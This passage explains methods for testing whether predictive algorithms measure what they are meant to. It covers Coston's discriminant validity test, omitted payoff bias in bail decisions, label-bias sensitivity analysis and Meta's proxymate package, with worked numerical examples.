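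The test needs enough people at each score. With 200 people from each group in the high band, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 2 to 22 points. With 50 from each, it runs from about −7 to 31, so the city could not rule out chance. Wide score bands can also create a false gap. If people who live alone cluster near the top of a band, they will have more falls than others in the band even if the score works equally well for everyone.

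A gap means that the score relates to Z differently in the two groups, but it doesn't show which measure is right. If people who live with others forget more of their falls, the error is in the survey.

Finding no gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A score unrelated to falls would show no gap if both groups fell equally often, so the tester should also check that Z rises with the score. The tester must also choose the right groups. A standard audit by race and sex would not have compared people who live alone with everyone else.

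### Retraining on another target

A tester who has the model's inputs can also retrain the model on a different target, as the researchers did with cost and illness in the US care programmes. Comparing the people each version ranks highest shows who would gain or lose a place.

Some of the difference between two lists is noise. Two models with the same target will disagree if they are trained on different halves of the data. If switching to a new target changes 30 of the 100 places on a list, but training on a different half of the data changes 20, the new target probably accounts for fewer than 30 of the changes.

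Similar lists do not show that either target is sound. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, trained two models on US law-school records. One predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, and the other whether the student would pass the bar exam. Both used only undergraduate grades and LSAT (law-school admission test) scores.

Coston measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first model had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam, and the second had the same figures to two decimal places. With only two inputs, the two models have little room to rank people differently from each other. Both targets could also miss the same thing, since neither measures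 whether someone becomes a good lawyer.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston's main contribution is a formal test of whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. The tester names a permissible proxy, which is a recorded outcome that reasonably stands in for the intended one, such as law-school grades for success as a student. The tester also names an impermissible proxy, which for ethical or practical reasons the score should not predict. This could be race in admissions or, for a tool that diagnoses depression, chronic pain, which often accompanies depression but may need different treatment.

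A sound score may still predict race to some extent, because past inequality has left race correlated with grades. The test therefore only requires the score to predict the permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. This turns "discriminant validity" from the earlier validity frameworks into a yes-or-no test.

With one permissible proxy, the test works like this:

1. The tester sets aside some people whose outcomes are known and uses them to convert the score f into a probability for each outcome separately. The conversion, called Platt scaling, is P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)), with different values of A and B for each outcome.
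2. For everyone else, the tester calculates how wrong each probability was. One measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the model gave an outcome an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 if it happened and 1.61 if it did not.
3. The tester subtracts each person's loss on the permissible proxy from their loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference Δᵢ means that the score predicted the permissible proxy better for that person.
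4. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test combines the differences. It ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, then puts the signs back and adds up the ranks: W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) × rank(|Δᵢ|).
5. The score passes if W is so high that it would rarely occur, usually at most 5% of the time, for a score that predicted both outcomes equally well.

Suppose five people have differences of 0.40, −0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and −0.30. Their signed ranks are 5, −2, 3, 1 and −4, which add up to 3. The maximum is 15, so this sum is far too small to pass the test.

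When there are several permissible proxies, the tester ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and notes the rank of the loss for the impermissible proxy. With three permissible proxies there are four ranks, so the average rank across people would be 2.5 if the score predicted all four outcomes equally well. A computer then shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times. The score passes if the shuffles rarely produce an average rank as high as the real one.

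This second version is more lenient than Coston's definition, which requires the score to predict the impermissible proxy worse than every permissible one. If race always came third out of four, its average rank would be 3, well above 2.5, and with a large sample the score would pass even though it predicted race better than one of the permissible proxies. A tester can avoid this by also comparing race with each permissible proxy separately.

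Running several tests raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Coston allows for this with Holm's correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167, and so on until one misses its threshold.

### Passing for gender and not for race

Coston applied the test to three models that predicted first-year law-school grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar. The first model was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's race or gender from the model's internal data, and the model is trained to prevent that prediction.

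| Model | Impermissible proxy | AUC for the impermissible proxy | AUC for the permissible proxies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gender | 0.50 | 0.63–0.76 | Passed |
| Ordinary | Race | 0.89 | 0.63–0.76 | Did not pass |
| Trained to hide race | Race | 0.64 | 0.60–0.65 | Did not pass |
| Trained to hide gender | Gender | 0.50 | 0.63–0.76 | Passed |

For the ordinary model, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people. Gender was the best-predicted for only 2.4%.

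Simpler methods would have given a different answer for the model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the permissible proxies, which looks reassuring. Both this model and the ordinary one would also have passed the test for race if Coston had skipped the recalibration in step 1. Their raw scores predicted an outcome that about half of students have, whereas 93% of the people in the data were white, so the scores fit race poorly even when they contained a lot of information about it.

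A simple calculation suggests that recalibration doesn't remove all the effects of how common each outcome is, although Coston argues that it does. Suppose a score contains no information about race or grades, so that after recalibration everyone has a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The log loss for race is then 0.07 for every white person, and the loss for grades is 0.69 for everyone. Race would therefore seem better predicted than grades for 93% of people.

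One of Coston's additional tests fits this explanation. It used high family income, which about 8% of applicants had, as the impermissible proxy. The model could barely predict income, with an AUC of 0.54, yet for 92% of people its loss was lower for income than for grades, and the model did not pass the test.

The ordinary model still raises a concern about race, because its AUC for race, 0.89, is far above the figures for grades and the bar exam, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is much weaker. Its AUC for race is within the range for the permissible proxies, so it may have failed the test mostly because so many people in the data were white. A fairer test would compare how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

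### Why failing to pass is inconclusive

The test limits the chance of passing a bad score to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of failing a sound one. A score may fail because it predicts the wrong thing, or because the sample was too small to show that it predicts the right thing. Coston therefore treats a pass as evidence that the score is sound, but a failure as inconclusive.

If a score fails and the sample is small, the recommended first step is to collect more data. If it still fails, the developers should reconsider the target before they train new models. They should also list any alternative models before testing starts, since someone who keeps adjusting a model until it passes will eventually succeed by luck. More data would probably not have helped with race in the law-school example, because the p-values were close to 1, which means the differences were firmly in the wrong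 direction.

Coston also tested the court tool COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS had AUCs of 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. It did not pass the test for age, and neither did a model that Coston trained on the same data. Young people were a minority of the defendants, so the problem with uncommon outcomes may have affected this result too.

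COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. However, the paper's appendix lists the same comparison as a clear pass, so it is best to treat the result as unsettled.

Even a clear pass would be little evidence that COMPAS measures crime because, as Coston points out, the test doesn't check whether arrests are a good record of crime. The data also include only defendants whom judges released, although courts use the score on all defendants.

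### Omitted payoff bias in bail decisions

Researchers often test an algorithm by comparing its decisions with those of the people it would advise. This comparison can mislead if those people have aims that the algorithm's target leaves out. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem omitted payoff bias and examines it in decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial.

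Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. Paula has a 30% chance of missing her court date and cares for two small children. Quentin has a 20% chance and no dependants. The judge counts a missed hearing as 10 units of harm, jailing Paula as 5 and jailing Quentin as 1.

| Choice | Expected harm from a missed hearing | Harm from jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release Paula, jail Quentin | 3 | 1 | 4 |
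| Release Quentin, jail Paula | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The judge releases Paula. An algorithm that predicts only missed hearings would release Quentin instead. A researcher who counted only missed hearings would conclude that the algorithm did better than the judge, even though its decision was worse by the judge's own standards.

Kleinberg and colleagues first faced another problem, that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied on New York City assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behavior of people whom only lenient judges release therefore shows what some of those jailed by strict judges would have done.

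They then checked whether the algorithm's gains worsened other outcomes judges might care about, such as violent crime and racial inequality. In one simulation, using the algorithm reduced crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

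This is good evidence that the algorithm was not simply trading one of these aims for another. But researchers can run this check only for aims they can measure in the data. Court records would not show that Paula has children, so some of the gains could still come from cases like hers.

### Whether any set of aims could explain the decisions

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, check whether any set of aims could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions of who will miss court, instead of listing the judges' possible aims.

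If a judge weighs the harm of jail against the harm of a missed hearing in the same way for all defendants of the same race and age group, the judge should release those below a single level of risk and jail those above it. The judge may know things about a defendant that the records don't contain, but the defendants released should still be less risky on average than those jailed.

To check this, the researchers need to know how risky the jailed defendants were, and they can use lenient judges' decisions to set an upper limit. Suppose a strict judge jails 40 of 100 defendants with similar predicted risk, and 6 of the 60 released miss court. Lenient judges jail only 10 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 of the 90 they release miss court. Even if all 10 they jailed would have missed court, the total would be 22. The strict judge's released defendants account for 6 of those, so at most 16 of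 the 40 jailed (40%) would have missed court. If the strict judge also releases people from a higher-risk band and 45% of them miss court, no single risk cut-off can explain both decisions.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013, who heard 243,118 cases in the main sample. At least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes, distinguishing too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. In simulations, replacing their decisions with a statistical rule produced outcomes at least as good under a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed hearing.

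The test depends on deciding which facts may affect the judge's aims and which matter only as signs of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that without such a restriction, any pattern of decisions could be called rational. They reached the same conclusion under several versions of the restriction. In one, the judge's aims could not depend on anything about the defendant. In the others, the aims could depend on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony.

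As Paula's case shows, a judge could still fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk if judges are more reluctant to jail parents and parents also miss court more often. The result is still stronger than a simple comparison of missed hearings, because it allows for many aims a judge might have and for information that only the judge had. It applies to New York before 2019, when the state changed its bail rules.

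### Sensitivity analysis when there is no better measure

Sometimes nobody has a better measurement. No survey records every crime, for example, and employers rarely have an independent measure of how productive their staff are. In these cases, a tester can assume different amounts of error in the target and see whether the decision changes.

In the earlier example of two job applicants, the employer assumed that managers give good reviews to 80% of the productive workers in Applicant B's group. That gave B a 60% chance of being productive, just behind Applicant A's 65%. If the share is d instead, B's 48% chance of a good review implies a 0.48 / d chance of being productive, and B moves ahead when d falls below 0.48 / 0.65, or about 74%. The employer therefore only needs to decide whether managers could plausibly be overlooking more than about 26% of the productive workers in that group,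 rather than find the exact value of d.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* uses sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs a model should have. When errors in the target are systematic, an extra input can improve predictions of the target while making predictions of the construct worse. Developers often give a model every input they have because they assume useless ones do no harm. This assumption is right when the target is accurate or its errors are random noise unrelated to the inputs.

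Suppose two people each have four past arrests. Police arrest someone for half of all offences in the first person's district and for a quarter in the second's. The first person has therefore committed 8 offences and the second 16. People's behaviour usually moves towards the average over time, so suppose each person's number of future offences is halfway between their past number and an average of 12.

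| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed district | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Lightly policed district | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3.5 |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the district improves its predictions of arrests but makes it rank the first person as more dangerous, even though the second will commit more offences.

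The paper gives a general rule for this. Let Y be the construct, Y′ the recorded target, X the existing inputs and Z the extra one. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out will not make predictions of Y worse, and will usually improve them, when

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is associated with more of the target but less of the construct, or the reverse. In the example, living in the heavily policed district is associated with more arrests but fewer offences. Developers can estimate the association with the target from their data, but they have to make an assumption about the association with the construct because they have no record of the construct.

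The researchers tested a range of assumptions using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on new arrests but had to simulate new offences. One model used a person's age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The simpler model predicted simulated offences better if people arrested in those areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, while the fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Developers cannot learn from the simulation which is true, but they can use it to see what they would have to believe to justify including the area.

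In a second test, the researchers had a better measure, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. They used a synthetic version of the data from the US care programmes and trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, without past costs or demographic details such as race, sex and age. The patients ranked highest by the model with fewer inputs included more with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every number of places tested. Removing inputs can therefore reduce the harm from a bad target.

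### Four levels of diagnosis in proxymate

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package, developed at Meta, that helps organisations that routinely use proxies decide which tests to run and in what order. The package compares a proxy with a "primary outcome", which is what the organisation would measure if doing so were faster or cheaper, using a sample of cases that have both. It groups its 46 checks into four levels.

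| Level | What the user checks | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the sample resembles everyone the proxy covers | Give more weight to under-represented cases, or collect new ones |
| Unit | Whether the proxy matches the primary outcome case by case | Recalibrate it, or replace it if it ranks cases badly |
| Estimate | Whether the proxy gives the right total or average | Adjust by the average error in the sample |
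| Domain | Whether the relationship holds in other periods, places or experiments | Adjust using past results, or widen the margin of error |

The order matters, as Meta found when it tried to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly ones that had already attracted suspicion. They classed 31.9% as scams. After weighting the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. (Darmon and colleagues changed the published figures slightly to protect confidential data.)

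One of the proxies had agreed closely with the experts on the accounts they reviewed, but after weighting, it caught only 17.3% of scams. Two others, both based on language models, caught about 30%. Meta rejected all three. If the team had skipped the first level and adjusted the average of the proxy that looked best, it would have estimated that 10.7% of accounts were scams. Even the 3.0% estimate is uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few accounts with large weights.

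A proxy can also be good enough for one question but not for another. Meta wanted to know whether changes to its products affected unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to show up. A model's early predictions were too noisy to rely on for individual customers, but they got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The team now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps, but not to measure how much.

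Correcting a proxy can also make it worse, because the correction comes from a limited sample and adds noise. Darmon and colleagues show that adjusting an average helps only if

|φ| > σ / √n

where φ is the proxy's bias, σ is the standard deviation of its errors on individual cases and n is the number of cases in the sample. If σ is 0.4 and n is 400, a bias smaller than 0.02 is not worth correcting.

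The package can compare a proxy with only one primary outcome at a time, and the user has to choose that outcome. If a hospital chose next year's spending, the cost algorithm could do well at every level.

### What the tester has to supply

Every one of these tests needs a second measurement or an assumption about one.

| Test | What the tester has to supply |
|---|---|
| Calibration against a second outcome | A second measure that is about equally accurate in each group |
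| Retraining | Records of another target that is closer to the construct |
| Coston's test | A decision about which outcomes are permissible |
| Tests for omitted payoffs | Data on people's other aims, or an assumption about what those aims depend on |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the error in the target |
| proxymate | A sample of cases with the right primary outcome |

A second measure with the same fault as the target can hide the problem, as when two scores both rely on arrests.

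None of the tests can show which values should count. One version of Rambachan and Ludwig's test allows a judge's aims to depend on the defendant's race, so a judge who jailed Black defendants at a lower level of risk than White ones could pass if the decisions were consistent within each group. That result would be correct, because the test checks for mistakes in the judge's predictions, and the fault here is in the judge's values.
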